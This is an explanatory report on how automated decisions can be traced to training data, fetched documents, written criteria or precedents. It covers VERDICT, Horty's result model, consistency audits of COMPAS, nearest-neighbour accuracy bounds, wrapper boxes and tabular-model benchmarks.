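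Retraining takes a lot of computing time, even in research on a narrow question. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of graphics-processor time for retraining, or nearly eight months on a single chip. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies reporting that the estimates can poorly predict what happens when researchers delete or reweight training passages for large language models.

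### Documents fetched for the answer

Many systems look up documents while answering, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. The lender's system might fetch its lending policy and C's file, give both to the model with N's application, and cite them in the reply. These documents need not be training text, since the lender could have written the policy after the model was trained.

The model computes its answer from these documents, so there is a computation link to them. The lender can also measure their influence without retraining anything, by running the model again without C's file, several times if the answers vary, and checking whether N is still refused. This test would show if the model cited a document that made no difference to its answer. It won't explain why the model takes C's default as a reason to refuse N, because that depends on what the model learned in training.

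OLMoTrace retrieves documents after the answer is finished, so removing one from its index couldn't change the answer. Liu and colleagues note that Google's Gemini app also has a feature that checks finished answers, but it searches the current web, where a page may be newer than the model. Both tools show links beside a paragraph, and the links alone don't show whether the model processed the document during training, while answering, or not at all.

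### Deciding from written criteria

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial without leaving the decision to the language model.

1. A language model translates the trial's written criteria into formal conditions, each with a pointer to the original text.
2. It looks for each condition in the patient's record and marks it as observed, imputed (a stated policy supplied a default value) or unresolved.
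3. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together, makes the decision. The patient is eligible if some way of filling in the unresolved conditions satisfies every criterion.
4. The solver then looks for the smallest set of changes that would reverse the result.
5. The language model puts all this into words but cannot alter the decision.

Suppose the lender's written criteria require an income of at least 28, fewer than three missed payments and no bankruptcy. The solver refuses N because 26 is less than 28, and that comparison is the trace. N's file doesn't mention bankruptcy, so "no bankruptcy" goes on the list of assumptions. An income of at least 28 would reverse the result. None of this refers to A, B, C, D or E.

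The tests compared VERDICT with other methods on two sets of patient–trial pairs, using the same underlying language models for all of them. Accuracy here means the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

| Test | VERDICT | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 552 pairs, labels from a panel of GPT-5 judges, using GPT-4.1 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| 363 pairs, official human judgements, using GPT-5-mini | 0.828 | 0.776 |

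The first margin is smaller than the statistical uncertainty in either score. The labels are also uncertain. A clinician judged 32 of the 552 pairs, chosen to include many on which the systems disagreed, and initially differed from the panel on 15. After reading the panel's reasoning, the clinician called ten of those 15 ambiguous. All the patient records were synthetic.

Of VERDICT's 59 errors on the second set, only 10 came from mistranslating the criteria or the record. In 31, the record lacked information and VERDICT filled the gap differently from the human judges. One patient in the first set, a 65-year-old man, had chest pain and breathlessness after a hip replacement. VERDICT found him eligible for a trial on blood clots in the lung, although the only inclusion criterion his record confirmed was that he was at least 18. It left a dozen items to check in person, including whether he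 had a clot. A rival system rejected him because the record contained no scan. The reference label was "eligible", but the disagreement is about how to treat missing information. The paper calls this a value judgement and warns that a strict policy would disadvantage patients with sparse records.

### Does changing the stated reason change the decision?

The most relevant test for someone who wants to contest a rejection uses the records of rejected patients. One language model edits each record to remove the reasons the system gave, another checks the edit, and the system decides again. If those were the real reasons, the system should now find the patient eligible.

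VERDICT reversed its decision in 84% of the accepted edits, compared with 27% to 65% for the other systems, which use a language model to both make and explain the decision. A patient who fixed exactly the problem one of those other systems gave as its reason for rejection would therefore often be rejected again. Explicitly prompting one of them to list the changes needed for eligibility raised its reversal rate only from 49% to 58%.

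VERDICT's reversals are guaranteed once the facts are in formal terms, because the solver calculates the conditions from the same constraints as the decision. The 84% measures the whole process, including rereading the edited record. VERDICT's lead is less certain than it looks, because a clinician found only 7 of its 15 sampled edits valid, compared with 86 of 103 for the other systems. Adjusting for this gives VERDICT 81% (95% interval 56% to 95%) and the best rival 73% (65% to 82%). The test also covered only rejections, although a patient may equally want to know what would end their eligibility.

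### What a patient could challenge

Suppose each kind of system has turned a patient away from a trial.

| What the patient receives | What the patient could dispute | How to find out if it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages with the same wording | whether a passage is accurate or quoted out of context | the match can't tell, since the passage may have had no effect |
| Training passages with a similar meaning | whether a passage concerns patients like them | the similarity can't tell, for the same reason |
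| Training passages with influence scores | whether a high-scoring passage is wrong | retrain without it, which only the developer can do |
| Documents the model fetched | whether a document is correct, current or relevant | run the model again with a corrected document or none |
| VERDICT's trace, assumptions and reversing conditions | a fact, a default value or the reading of a criterion | correct it and run the solver again |

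A patient who finds that VERDICT has misread a kidney test can fix the mistake by correcting the value, without knowing which training passage caused the language model's error. But the patient has to notice the mistake first, and according to the paper, a formal trace may discourage people from checking the facts that went into it. The solver proves only that the decision follows from those facts and the criteria.

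VERDICT also gives the patient no way to argue that a criterion is unreasonable, or to learn how earlier patients with similar results fared. It also needs existing criteria. A clinical trial has them in writing, but a lender that wants to predict default usually has to work them out from past borrowers.

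## Treating training examples as precedents

A lender without written criteria can still commit itself to treating new applicants consistently with past ones. Common-law courts do this when they follow precedent, and researchers in AI and law have turned part of that practice into rules that a computer can check. The philosopher John Horty set out one of the best-known versions, the result model, in papers from 2004 and 2011. It covers only a fortiori reasoning, in which a court that found for one plaintiff must also find for any later plaintiff whose facts are at least as favourable. A lender can apply the model to training data by treating each row as a decided case, which gives it a precise way to link new decisions to precedents.

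### Forced outcomes

*A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) describes a case by its value on each of several dimensions. A dimension is a set of possible values with a direction, which specifies the outcome that higher or lower values favour. For the lender, lower income and more missed payments both favour default. One applicant is at least as strong for default as another if the first applicant's value on every dimension favours default at least as much as the second's. This ranking is called the strength order.

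A past case forces its outcome for any new applicant whose features each favor that outcome at least as much. For example, a past defaulter forces default for anyone who earns the same or less and has missed as many payments or more. A past repayer forces repayment for anyone who earns the same or more and has missed as many payments or fewer. The comparison doesn't weight the features or measure distances between cases.

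D's case therefore forces the outcome "default" for an applicant with an income of 20 and three missed payments. If the lender has promised to follow such precedents, it has to refuse the loan.

No past case forces an outcome for N. The defaults by C and D don't apply, and neither do the three repayments, because those borrowers all earned more than N.

A case base is complete if it forces an outcome for every possible applicant. The lender's is far from complete. With incomes in whole thousands from 20 to 45 and up to three missed payments, there are 104 possible applicants. The five past cases force default for 10 of them and repayment for 43, and leave 51 undecided. More data would help, but van Woerkom and colleagues prove that no finite case base can be complete with some dimensions, such as age and number of past offences. The same argument applies to loans, because someone can always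 earn more than every past defaulter and have missed more payments than every past repayer. In this table, an applicant with an income of 27 and three missed payments meets both conditions.

Some past cases are redundant as precedents. B repaid with a lower income and more missed payments than A, so B's case already forces the outcome "repaid" for A and for everyone A's case covers. The lender could therefore drop A from its precedents without changing any forced outcome. A landmark is a case that is not forced by any other case with the same outcome. Here the landmarks are B, C, D and E.

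### One contrary case

A case is inconsistent if another case forces the opposite outcome for it. The lender's five cases are all consistent because nobody who repaid was at least as strong for default as C or D.

Suppose the lender adds F, who had an income of 20 and three missed payments but repaid. C and D defaulted despite being better placed than F, so all three cases are now inconsistent, and consistency falls from 100% to 50%. F also forces repayment for N, who earns more and has missed fewer payments. For an applicant exactly like F, the precedents would force both repayment and default. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) calls this a conflict of precedents, and notes that the facts alone then leave the answer uncertain. A court might prefer the newer decision or the one from the higher court, but loan outcomes have no such authority over one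 another.

If we add G, who earned 45, had missed no payments and defaulted, then G forces default for everyone else in the table, while F forces repayment for C, D and G. These two unlikely borrowers make every case inconsistent, which reduces consistency to zero, and both outcomes are forced for N.

In the result model, adding cases never removes a forced outcome. If a thousand more people like F defaulted, the one who repaid would have almost no effect on a nearest-neighbour average, but the result model would still force the outcome of repayment for N.

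### Arguing from the training data

In 2022, Prakken and Ratsma used the result model to explain the decisions of black-box systems. Their method imitates an argument between lawyers. It cites the most similar training example with the same outcome, looks for differences that weaken the comparison, and then looks for other differences that make up for them. Van Woerkom (2025) reviews and extends the method in a doctoral dissertation also called *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*.

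Suppose a black box refuses an applicant with an income of 28 and five missed payments. The lender cites C, who defaulted. The applicant objects that C earned only 26, and the lender replies that the applicant's two additional missed payments make up for the higher income. The strength order doesn't determine which differences can compensate for which, so someone has to decide that beforehand.

The lender would find it harder to defend refusing N by citing C, because N has missed one fewer payment than C and is no worse in any other way. If N cited E, who repaid after missing as many payments as N, the lender could at least answer that E earned nine thousand more.

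The method constructs these arguments after the decision, and the black box may not have used C's case at all. The method therefore gives reasons for the decision without providing a computation link.

An auditor can also use the result model by treating a system's own past decisions, rather than its training data, as precedents and counting how many of them conflict.

### How well data obey precedent

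Van Woerkom and colleagues measured the consistency of nine datasets. They compared two statistical methods for setting the directions of the dimensions. The first correlates each fact with the outcome separately, and the second uses logistic regression, which estimates the chance of an outcome from all the facts together. Where the two methods gave different results, the table shows the correlation figure first.

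| Data | Cases | Landmarks | Consistent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone customers | 7,010 | 1,259 / 6,009 | 59.2% / 95.6% |
| University admissions | 500 | 41 / 90 | 80.2% / 91.2% |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 23 | 98.8% / 100% |
| Reoffending, six facts | 5,873 | 88 | 8.1% |
| Reoffending, age and past offences only | 1,342 | 12 | 4.2% |
| The same two facts, with outcomes set by a rule | 907 | 6 | 100% |
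| Dutch law on wrongful acts | 1,024 | 18 | 98.6% |
| Fictional welfare benefit | 99,988 | 634 / 462 | 71.1% / 48.5% |
| Welfare benefit, four facts | 32,876 | 10 / 5 | 67.3% / 66% |

The first three sets are at least partly artificial. The mushrooms fit the model very well, since 23 landmarks force the outcomes of more than 8,000 other cases without conflict under logistic regression. The telephone customers are almost as consistent under that method, but 6,009 of the 7,010 are landmarks. Few of these customers can serve as precedents for one another, so there is little opportunity for conflict. A consistency score therefore means little without the number of landmarks.

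The reoffending data are records from Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016. ProPublica alleged that COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, discriminated by race. Later researchers found serious problems in that analysis, but they still use the data. For this test, van Woerkom and colleagues used whether the defendants reoffended in the following two years and ignored the program's scores. The six facts were age, sex, the seriousness of the charge, days in jail, days in custody and the number of past offences.

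Only 473 of the 5,873 cases were consistent. The 88 landmarks force the outcomes of all the other cases, and two of these landmarks cause much of the conflict. One is the case of a 23-year-old man charged with a felony, with 11 past offences and 70 days in jail, who did not reoffend. His case forces "will not reoffend" for 4,036 people, 1,765 of whom did reoffend. The other is the case of a 49-year-old woman charged with a misdemeanour, with no past offences and no time in jail, who reoffended. Her case forces "will reoffend" for nearly 5,000 people, 2,296 of whom did not reoffend. These two cases correspond to F and G in the loan example.

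Van Woerkom and colleagues conclude that reoffending does not follow precedent. An offence by an older woman with a clean record hardly affects what other people do. But we could expect someone who assigns risk ratings to rate similar people alike. To test this, Van Woerkom and colleagues replaced the real outcomes with the results of a simple rule that predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and anyone with more than three. The relabelled data were fully consistent, with six landmarks.

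That result was inevitable, because under this rule being younger or having more past offences can never turn a "yes" into a "no". It still shows why the source of the labels matters. The loan table records repayments and defaults, which are outcomes that nobody chose with consistency in mind. A lender with thousands of borrowers should expect a few surprising outcomes, and should be wary of treating them as binding precedents.

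### Auditing the COMPAS scores

In a second study, *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) looked at the program itself. They added a definition of consistency to a version of the result model they had developed a year earlier for outcomes with more than two values. In this version, past cases set upper and lower limits on the outcome of a new case. Suppose a 30-year-old woman with one past offence scored 5 for risk, and a 20-year-old man with four scored 8. A 25-year-old woman with two past offences has risk factors at least as strong as the first person's and no stronger than the second's, so she should score between 5 and 8, and a score of 4 would be inconsistent.

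They applied this to 11,671 rows, each with three risk scores, for failing to appear in court, reoffending and violent reoffending. COMPAS produces a raw score, which can be almost any number. It then converts the score into a decile from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference group, and summarises the decile as low, medium or high. The facts available were age at assessment, age at first arrest, sex, past offences and whether the person had a partner.

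With directions chosen by hand, between 0% and 7% of the scores were consistent. The figure was 0% for all the raw scores and highest for the low, medium and high labels. The measure is strict, since a conflict with any one of thousands of other people makes a case inconsistent, and even a tiny difference between raw scores can create a conflict. But the program's developers had described the scores as based largely on regression, and an ordinary regression should have passed this test.

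Van Woerkom proves that a model must pass this test if it multiplies each fact by a weight, adds up the results and, in some cases, applies a further formula that always rises or always falls. If one defendant is at least as risky as another on every fact, each term in the sum is at least as large, so the total is too. The two scores therefore cannot conflict, provided the auditor has all the facts and knows whether each one raises or lowers the score. In principle, an outsider who found a conflict could disprove a company's claim to use such a model, even without seeing the weights.

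However, the outsider would need all the inputs, and van Woerkom and colleagues think missing inputs are the most likely cause of the low figures. COMPAS also uses information that ProPublica did not obtain, such as details about drug problems, education and work. In the example above, a score of 4 for the 25-year-old would make sense if the 30-year-old had a serious drug problem and she did not.

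This explanation is plausible but untested. Van Woerkom repeated the analysis with a fuller version of the data, which included nine inputs to the general reoffending score and thirteen to the violent one. The raw scores were still 0% consistent, though some inputs remained missing. Rudin and colleagues, who compiled the fuller data, suggest instead that the score depends on age in a nonlinear way, which the company disputes. Nonlinearity alone would not explain the conflicts if the score always falls with age, because a defendant would still never score higher for being older.

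### Supervision levels and a conversion problem

COMPAS also recommends how closely to supervise each person, on a scale from 1 to 4. It bases these recommendations mainly on the risk scores, which are in the data, so missing inputs should matter much less. Van Woerkom and colleagues tested about 12,000 recommendations against the three scores.

| Form of the risk scores | Consistent, directions set by hand | Consistent, directions set by linear regression |
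|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 84% | 82% |
| Deciles | 100% | 22% |
| Low, medium or high | 72% | 0% |

With sensible directions, the recommendations follow the deciles perfectly. But consistency should not be able to rise from 84% to 100%, because the dissertation proves that grouping scores into deciles can never increase it. Grouping removes small differences between people, so more past cases apply to each person and there are more chances for conflict.

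The error had to be in the deciles. One man had a raw score of 0.14 for general reoffending and a decile of 7, while another had a lower raw score, 0.11, and a higher decile, 8. Van Woerkom and colleagues then tested the conversion from raw scores to deciles, treating the raw score as the only fact and the decile as the outcome. The violent reoffending scores were fully consistent, but only 23% of the general reoffending scores and 47% of the failure-to-appear scores were. The cut-off points in the company's manual reproduced few of the deciles for any of the three.

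They called this an error in the data and could only speculate about its cause. A year later, van Woerkom attributed it to the use of several reference groups. He linked any two people whose deciles could not come from the same set of cut-off points, then sorted everyone into groups with no linked pairs. The general reoffending and failure-to-appear scores each needed at least three groups. Some groups were more than 99.5% male, although the sorting program's input did not include sex. This suggests that the company used separate reference groups for men. The general scores have two of these mostly male groups, so even two men can be scored on different scales.

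A COMPAS decile of 7 can represent a higher raw score than a decile of 8. The consistency check exposed this problem, which had been largely overlooked in the many studies that compare deciles across all defendants.

Van Woerkom proposes consistency with precedent as a concrete definition of fairness for automated decisions. Auditing for this consistency can rule out some kinds of arbitrary treatment, but it can't show whether the decisions are good. A lender that refused everyone would be perfectly consistent, as would one that applied a foolish rule without exception.

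### Choosing directions

The difference between 22% and 0% in the table comes from the method of choosing directions, since both columns used the same deciles and recommendations. Regression may have gone wrong because the three risk scores overlap, which can give one of them a misleading sign, but the paper does not explain the drop.

Separate correlations have their own faults. In the COMPAS data, 28% of Asian defendants reoffended, the lowest rate of any racial group, compared with 40% of white defendants. The correlation method ranked white defendants as the least likely to reoffend and put Asian defendants a little over halfway up the order. This happened because Asian defendants made up only 0.4% of the data, and the correlation for such a small group is always close to zero.

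For income and missed payments, anyone at the bank could choose the directions. The number of previous loans is harder, because it might indicate experience or debt. To explain a black box, van Woerkom and colleagues suggest taking the directions from the black box itself. This would represent its behavior more faithfully, but it would also carry over any direction it had learned wrongly.

### Facts that interact

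A fact can favour different outcomes depending on the other facts. The result model doesn't allow for this because it treats each dimension independently. Prakken and Sartor gave a counterexample in 1998: rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, but together they might be a reason to go.

The fictional welfare benefit, which helps pensioners pay to visit a spouse in hospital, has the same problem. The hospital must be less than 50 units away if the spouse is an in-patient and at least 50 units away if the spouse is an out-patient, so greater distance helps some applicants and harms others. In the version with four facts, one refused case forced refusal for every possible applicant, including everyone entitled to the benefit.

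When van Woerkom and colleagues removed distance, type of patient and sex, and adjusted the eligibility rule to match, the remaining data were 100% consistent. That confirms the diagnosis, but a real benefits office couldn't drop conditions from the law. It could replace distance and type of patient with a single fact, whether the distance condition is met, if someone knew that the two had to be considered together. A lender learning from past borrowers often wouldn't know which facts to combine in this way.

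### Applicants whom no case decides

Adding facts makes forced outcomes rarer, because a new applicant has to match or exceed the precedent on every fact. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) considers a model of trade secrets law with 26 factors, each either present or absent. These factors allow about 67 million different cases, so a lawyer can nearly always find a difference that stops a precedent from applying.

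The paper proposes applying precedents to separate issues instead of whole cases. One issue is whether the owner took measures to keep outsiders from learning the secret. It depends on two factors, so there are only four possible situations to decide. Fewer than 150 precedents would settle every issue in the model, and an earlier program in the same field used more than 180. A lender could do the same by deciding separately whether an applicant can afford the loan and whether they have a good payment record, as long as its files contained past findings on each question.

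Another response is to leave the undecided cases to people. The Dutch police use a form of the result model in a system that helps staff identify fraudulent web shops. For N, the lender's software would report that no precedent applies, and a loan officer would have to decide and take responsibility for the reasons.

### Outcomes without reasons

Judges usually explain their decisions, and the explanation affects how widely a precedent applies. Horty's second model, the reason model, includes that explanation. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes each case in this model as having three parts: the facts, the outcome, and the facts that the judge considered sufficient for that outcome despite those favouring the other side.

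Suppose a loan officer refused someone with a low income and a recent missed payment, despite a long record of steady work. The next applicant also has a low income and steady work, but no missed payments. Under the result model, the earlier refusal doesn't apply, because the new applicant has a stronger application. If the officer had written that low income alone outweighed steady work, the reason model would require another refusal.

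Training data rarely contain such reasons. Van Woerkom and colleagues say that this is why research on training examples uses the result model, which needs only facts and an outcome. This makes the method practical, but it loses part of what gives a precedent its authority. The lender approved C, and C's row shows that C defaulted. Nobody judged that an income of 26 and three missed payments were sufficient grounds for refusing a loan.

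### Missing facts and intermediate conclusions

The original result model also requires every case to include every fact and to go from the facts to the outcome in a single step. Van Woerkom's dissertation relaxes both requirements.

If a precedent lacks a fact, van Woerkom's version compares only the facts it does contain. Suppose D's file gave an income of 22 but no payment history. D's case would then force the outcome "default" for anyone earning 22 or less, even with no missed payments. The missing fact makes the precedent apply to more people. This is reasonable if, as van Woerkom assumes, the decision-maker knew only the income and considered it sufficient, but not if the lender lost a page of the file.

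A gap in the new applicant's file is easier to handle. Odekerken and colleagues, whose work the dissertation describes, developed versions of the method for facts known only to lie within a range. If an applicant earns 20 and has missed between two and five payments, D's full record forces default whatever the exact number.

The other extension lets cases support intermediate conclusions. A judge deciding on bail might first assess the risk of reoffending, then weigh it against the defendant's ties to the community and history of appearing in court. Different precedents can govern the two steps.

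Suppose a loan officer once rated three missed payments as a poor record but approved the loan because the applicant had an income of 40. Another applicant, with an income of 24 and six missed payments, also had a poor record and was refused. Now someone applies with an income of 23 and four missed payments. Neither earlier case directly forces a refusal, since the refused applicant had missed more payments. But together they force one in two steps. The first case forces the rating "poor", since four missed payments is worse than three, and the second forces refusal for anyone with a poor record and an income of 24 or less.

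Trevor Bench-Capon objects that models like this can give wrong results because they ignore how strongly an intermediate conclusion holds. Six missed payments make a much worse record than four, and the earlier refusal may have depended on that. *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint* (2025) replies that a hierarchical result model can deal with his examples. Intermediate conclusions have degrees in the most general version in the dissertation. If the officer had rated the badness of the record with three missed payments as 3 out of 5 and the one with six as 5 out of 5, the new applicant's rating would have to be at least 3, which is not enough to force a refusal. To use this version, the lender would need a rating for each past applicant's record, which its table doesn't include.

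## What traceability costs in accuracy

A lender that wants to compute each decision from a few past borrowers has fewer models to choose from, and a model it rules out may predict default better. The simplest rule copies the outcome of the nearest past case, and a 1967 theorem limits how much accuracy the lender can lose by using it.

### The price of citing one person

Some errors are unavoidable because two applicants with the same income and payment record can have different outcomes. Let r be the probability of the less likely outcome for an applicant with a given set of recorded facts. The best possible rule always predicts the more likely outcome, so it is wrong with probability r. The average of r over all applicants, R, is the lowest error rate any rule can achieve using the recorded facts.

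Now give the lender unlimited past cases, so that the nearest one has practically the same facts as the new applicant. Copying its outcome is a mistake whenever the two outcomes differ. Either the past applicant had the less likely outcome and the new one has the more likely, or the reverse. Each of these has probability r(1 − r), which makes 2r(1 − r) in total. Averaging over all applicants gives the bound that Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, proved for two possible outcomes:

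error of the nearest-case rule ≤ 2R(1 − R)

If R is 10%, the nearest-case rule is wrong at most 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, explained the result by saying that, in a sense, the nearest neighbour contains half of the classification information in an infinite sample. The original proof relied on assumptions about how the cases are distributed. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gave two proofs without them.

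The rule's error rate reaches 18% only if every applicant is equally hard to predict. If four in five applicants are perfectly predictable and the outcome for the fifth is a coin toss, R is still 10%, but the nearest-case rule is also wrong only 10% of the time, because any rule is wrong on half of the coin tosses. Citing a single person adds the most error when many applicants are fairly predictable but not entirely so, because the lender may cite one of the exceptions.

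### More neighbours and more columns

A vote among several neighbours makes such exceptions less important. If r is 10% for everyone, the less likely outcome wins a vote of three only 2.8% of the time. The error rate falls from 18% with one neighbour to 12.2% with three and 10.7% with five. For any distribution of applicants and an odd k of at least 5, Devroye, in *On the Asymptotic Probability of Error in Nonparametric Discrimination*, showed that the error with unlimited data is at most (1 + a)R, where

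a = 0.34 × √k ÷ (k − 3.25) × (1 + 0.97 ÷ √(k − 3))

With 25 neighbours and R at 10%, this comes to about 10.9%, so voting removes nearly all the loss. But a refusal letter would then have to cite 25 people, and few applicants could check them all.

Real lenders also have limited data, and each extra neighbour is less like the applicant than the one before. If all five of the lender's past borrowers vote, N gets the loan, but so would any other applicant, because three of the five repaid.

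The more columns the data has, the further the nearest past examples are from a new case. Suppose a lender has 100,000 past borrowers, spread evenly over the range of every column, and wants a box around the new applicant that contains ten of them. With two columns, the box has to cover 1% of each column's range. With ten columns it has to cover 40%, and with fifty, 83%. A "similar" borrower could then differ from the applicant by a large part of the range in almost any column. Real columns overlap in what they measure, which usually makes the problem milder but doesn't remove it.

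Irrelevant columns reduce accuracy further. Suppose the lender adds the day of the month each person was born, and N and A were born on the 3rd and C on the 20th. If one day counts as much as one thousand of income, A is now nearer to N than C is, even though A earns 14 thousand more and has never missed a payment. A decision tree could ignore the birthday column, but a hand-set distance counts every column.

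### Wrapper boxes

One way around this is to have a neural network arrange the cases first. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) trains a language model on a task, then replaces its final step with a simple classifier whose decisions can be traced to training examples. The classifier works on each text's coordinates from the layer before the output. The paper tests three classifiers, each of which gives a new text the most common label among a set of training examples. The first uses the five nearest examples, the second uses those in the same leaf of a decision tree, and the third sorts the examples into as many clusters as there are labels and uses those in the nearest cluster.

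One task, with 6,980 training examples, was to recognise toxic statements. The other, with about 549,000 training pairs, was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows each network's accuracy and the change in percentage points when a wrapper replaces the final step.

| Task | Network | Network's own accuracy | Five neighbours | Decision tree | Clusters |
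|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic statements | BART-large | 80.9% | +0.7 | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| Toxic statements | DeBERTa-large | 82.8% | +1.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Toxic statements | Flan-T5-large | 81.4% | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Sentence pairs | BART-large | 90.3% | +0.1 | −0.9 | −2.8 |
| Sentence pairs | DeBERTa-large | 91.8% | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Sentence pairs | Flan-T5-large | 90.9% | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

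Su and colleagues call the wrappers largely comparable to the networks. That seems fair for the sentence-pair test, which had nearly 10,000 cases. The toxicity test had only 940, so it could easily have missed a real difference of two or three points.

Models with similar accuracy can make different decisions. The published scores for DeBERTa on toxic statements imply that the network correctly flagged 210 of the 284 toxic statements and wrongly flagged 88 of the 656 harmless ones. The five-neighbour wrapper correctly flagged 194 and wrongly flagged 63. It got nine more statements right than the network, but classified at least 41 differently, or 4.4% of the total. The decision tree's accuracy differed from the network's by about two statements, yet it and the network must have disagreed on at least 7%. These figures are minimums because changes in opposite directions within the toxic or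 harmless group cancel out.

Su and colleagues stress that the wrapper's citations explain the wrapper's decisions, not the network's. An organisation that wants the citations to explain the decisions it actually makes therefore has to use the wrapper's output instead of the network's.

Some citations are also of little use. The cluster wrapper does well because the network has already separated the labels almost completely. With DeBERTa, one cluster held 5,154 harmless statements and 26 toxic ones, so a full explanation of a "harmless" verdict from this cluster would list all 5,180. Showing only the nearest example can mislead. For instance, the five-neighbour wrapper gave the verdict "harmless" to a statement opposing government services for people who cannot help themselves, although the nearest training example was labelled "harmful".

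Even a short and complete list may not help someone who wants to contest the result. Su and colleagues deleted the nearest examples that supported a decision until the vote changed, which took a median of 211 deletions on the toxicity task. Someone who discredited all five cited examples would usually find that the next five supported the same decision. The true effect of the deletions might differ, because the network had learned its coordinates from the deleted examples and was not retrained without them.

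### Retrieval-based models for tables

Lenders keep most of their records in tables, and boosted trees have long been the standard model for such data. Several newer models instead look up past rows when making a prediction. ModernNCA trains a network to place rows with similar outcomes close together, then predicts by averaging the outcomes of past rows, with closer rows given more weight. TabR, from 2023, also retrieves the nearest rows, but passes them and their outcomes through further network layers. Its predictions still depend on those rows, but an applicant could not reproduce the calculation by hand.

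*TabArena* (2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, several of them about credit. It included ModernNCA, ordinary nearest neighbours and LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, but not TabR. It ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means an expected win on 91% of datasets. The second column of figures below measures the size of the losses, as how much lower the best model's error was than the listed model's on each dataset, averaged over the datasets.

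| Model, tuned and with several versions combined | Elo | Best model's error was lower by | Seconds per 1,000 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 984 | 23.3% | 1.80 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 1286 | 14.4% | 0.20 |
| ModernNCA | 1425 | 8.4% | 8.15 |
| LightGBM | 1527 | 8.3% | 2.64 |

LightGBM would be expected to beat nearest neighbours on about 96% of datasets and ModernNCA on 64%. LightGBM and ModernNCA have practically the same average gap to the best model. Learning the distances therefore recovers most of what plain nearest neighbours lose, as it did for the wrapper boxes. For yes-or-no outcomes, "error" here measures how badly a model ranks people by risk, not the share of wrong decisions.

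ModernNCA ranked first on the data used for tuning but only sixth on fresh data, and trying more than about 25 settings made it worse. A lender that compared models on its tuning data would wrongly conclude that ModernNCA can cite past examples without losing accuracy. Combining several versions of the model also lengthens the list of citations, since each version has its own nearest rows.

The ratings have changed since 2025. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, which copied the public leaderboard on 10 June 2026, lists TabPFN-3 first among single models, with an Elo rating of 1673. LightGBM has 1433 and ModernNCA 1390, which are too close to rank given the uncertainty in each. TabDPT, a retrieval-based model, has 1459, slightly above LightGBM. Elo ratings depend on which models take part, so these numbers are not comparable with those from 2025.

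TabPFN-3 and TabDPT are pretrained on large numbers of other tables and take the lender's own past rows as part of the input, much as a language model is given a fetched document. TabPFN-3's output is not an average of past outcomes, and no short list of rows explains it. But the lender could delete C's row and rerun the model without retraining, which makes an influence link much easier to check than in a boosted tree. The most accurate models for small tables may therefore make it fairly easy to test whether a past row affected a decision, even though it is hard to cite particular rows as the explanation.

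*TabArena* tests models on randomly chosen rows from the same period and source as the training data, which makes past cases look more useful than they may be in practice. A lender has to predict what future applicants will do, and a hospital may want to use a model built on other hospitals' patients. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 models on 142 datasets, including some that imitate those situations. Pretrained models did well on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Boosted trees and ordinary neural networks still did better on larger tables and on groups that the training data did not cover, such as patients at a new hospital. Some of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which makes the pretrained model TabPFN, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failures.

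### Rudin's argument and the replies

Some researchers deny that traceability usually reduces accuracy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this view in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her claim is mainly about data with meaningful columns, such as criminal records or loan files. She argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on such data when it is carefully prepared.

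There are two arguments that a model people can understand need not be less accurate. The first is that an analyst who understands a model can see what is wrong with it, correct the data and train it again, which may improve accuracy more than switching algorithms would. The second is that if a dataset allows very many models of nearly the same accuracy, at least one of them is probably simple enough to understand. In the COMPAS data from Florida, for example, a short rule based on age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as the commercial program did.

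The benchmark results count against a general version of this claim. The Explainable Boosting Machine adds up a separate curve for each column, plus a few for pairs of columns, so people can see how every column affects the prediction. LightGBM would be expected to beat it on about 80% of datasets based on the 2025 ratings and 72% based on the 2026 ratings. But its average error is only modestly higher than LightGBM's. If the best model's error on a dataset were 10, the average gaps would put LightGBM's error at about 10.9 and the Explainable Boosting Machine's at about 11.7.

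Rudin could reply that *TabArena* leaves out the step that matters most to her, because it takes each dataset's columns as they are. *TabArena* acknowledges in its limitations section that better-designed columns could change the ranking. A proper test of her claim would give two teams the same lending problem and the same number of months, with only one team using interpretable models, which a benchmark that runs every model automatically can't do. The COMPAS example is also weaker than it looks, because the commercial program may not have been very accurate.

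Even if a good interpretable model exists, finding it can take a lot of computing and expert time, which a lender may not want to spend on small loans. Photographs and free text pose another problem because they have no meaningful columns. The usual answer for images is a prototype network, which was nearly as accurate as an ordinary network on bird photographs, and there is similar evidence for wrapper boxes on text. Both methods rely on a representation that people can't inspect, so only their last step is interpretable.

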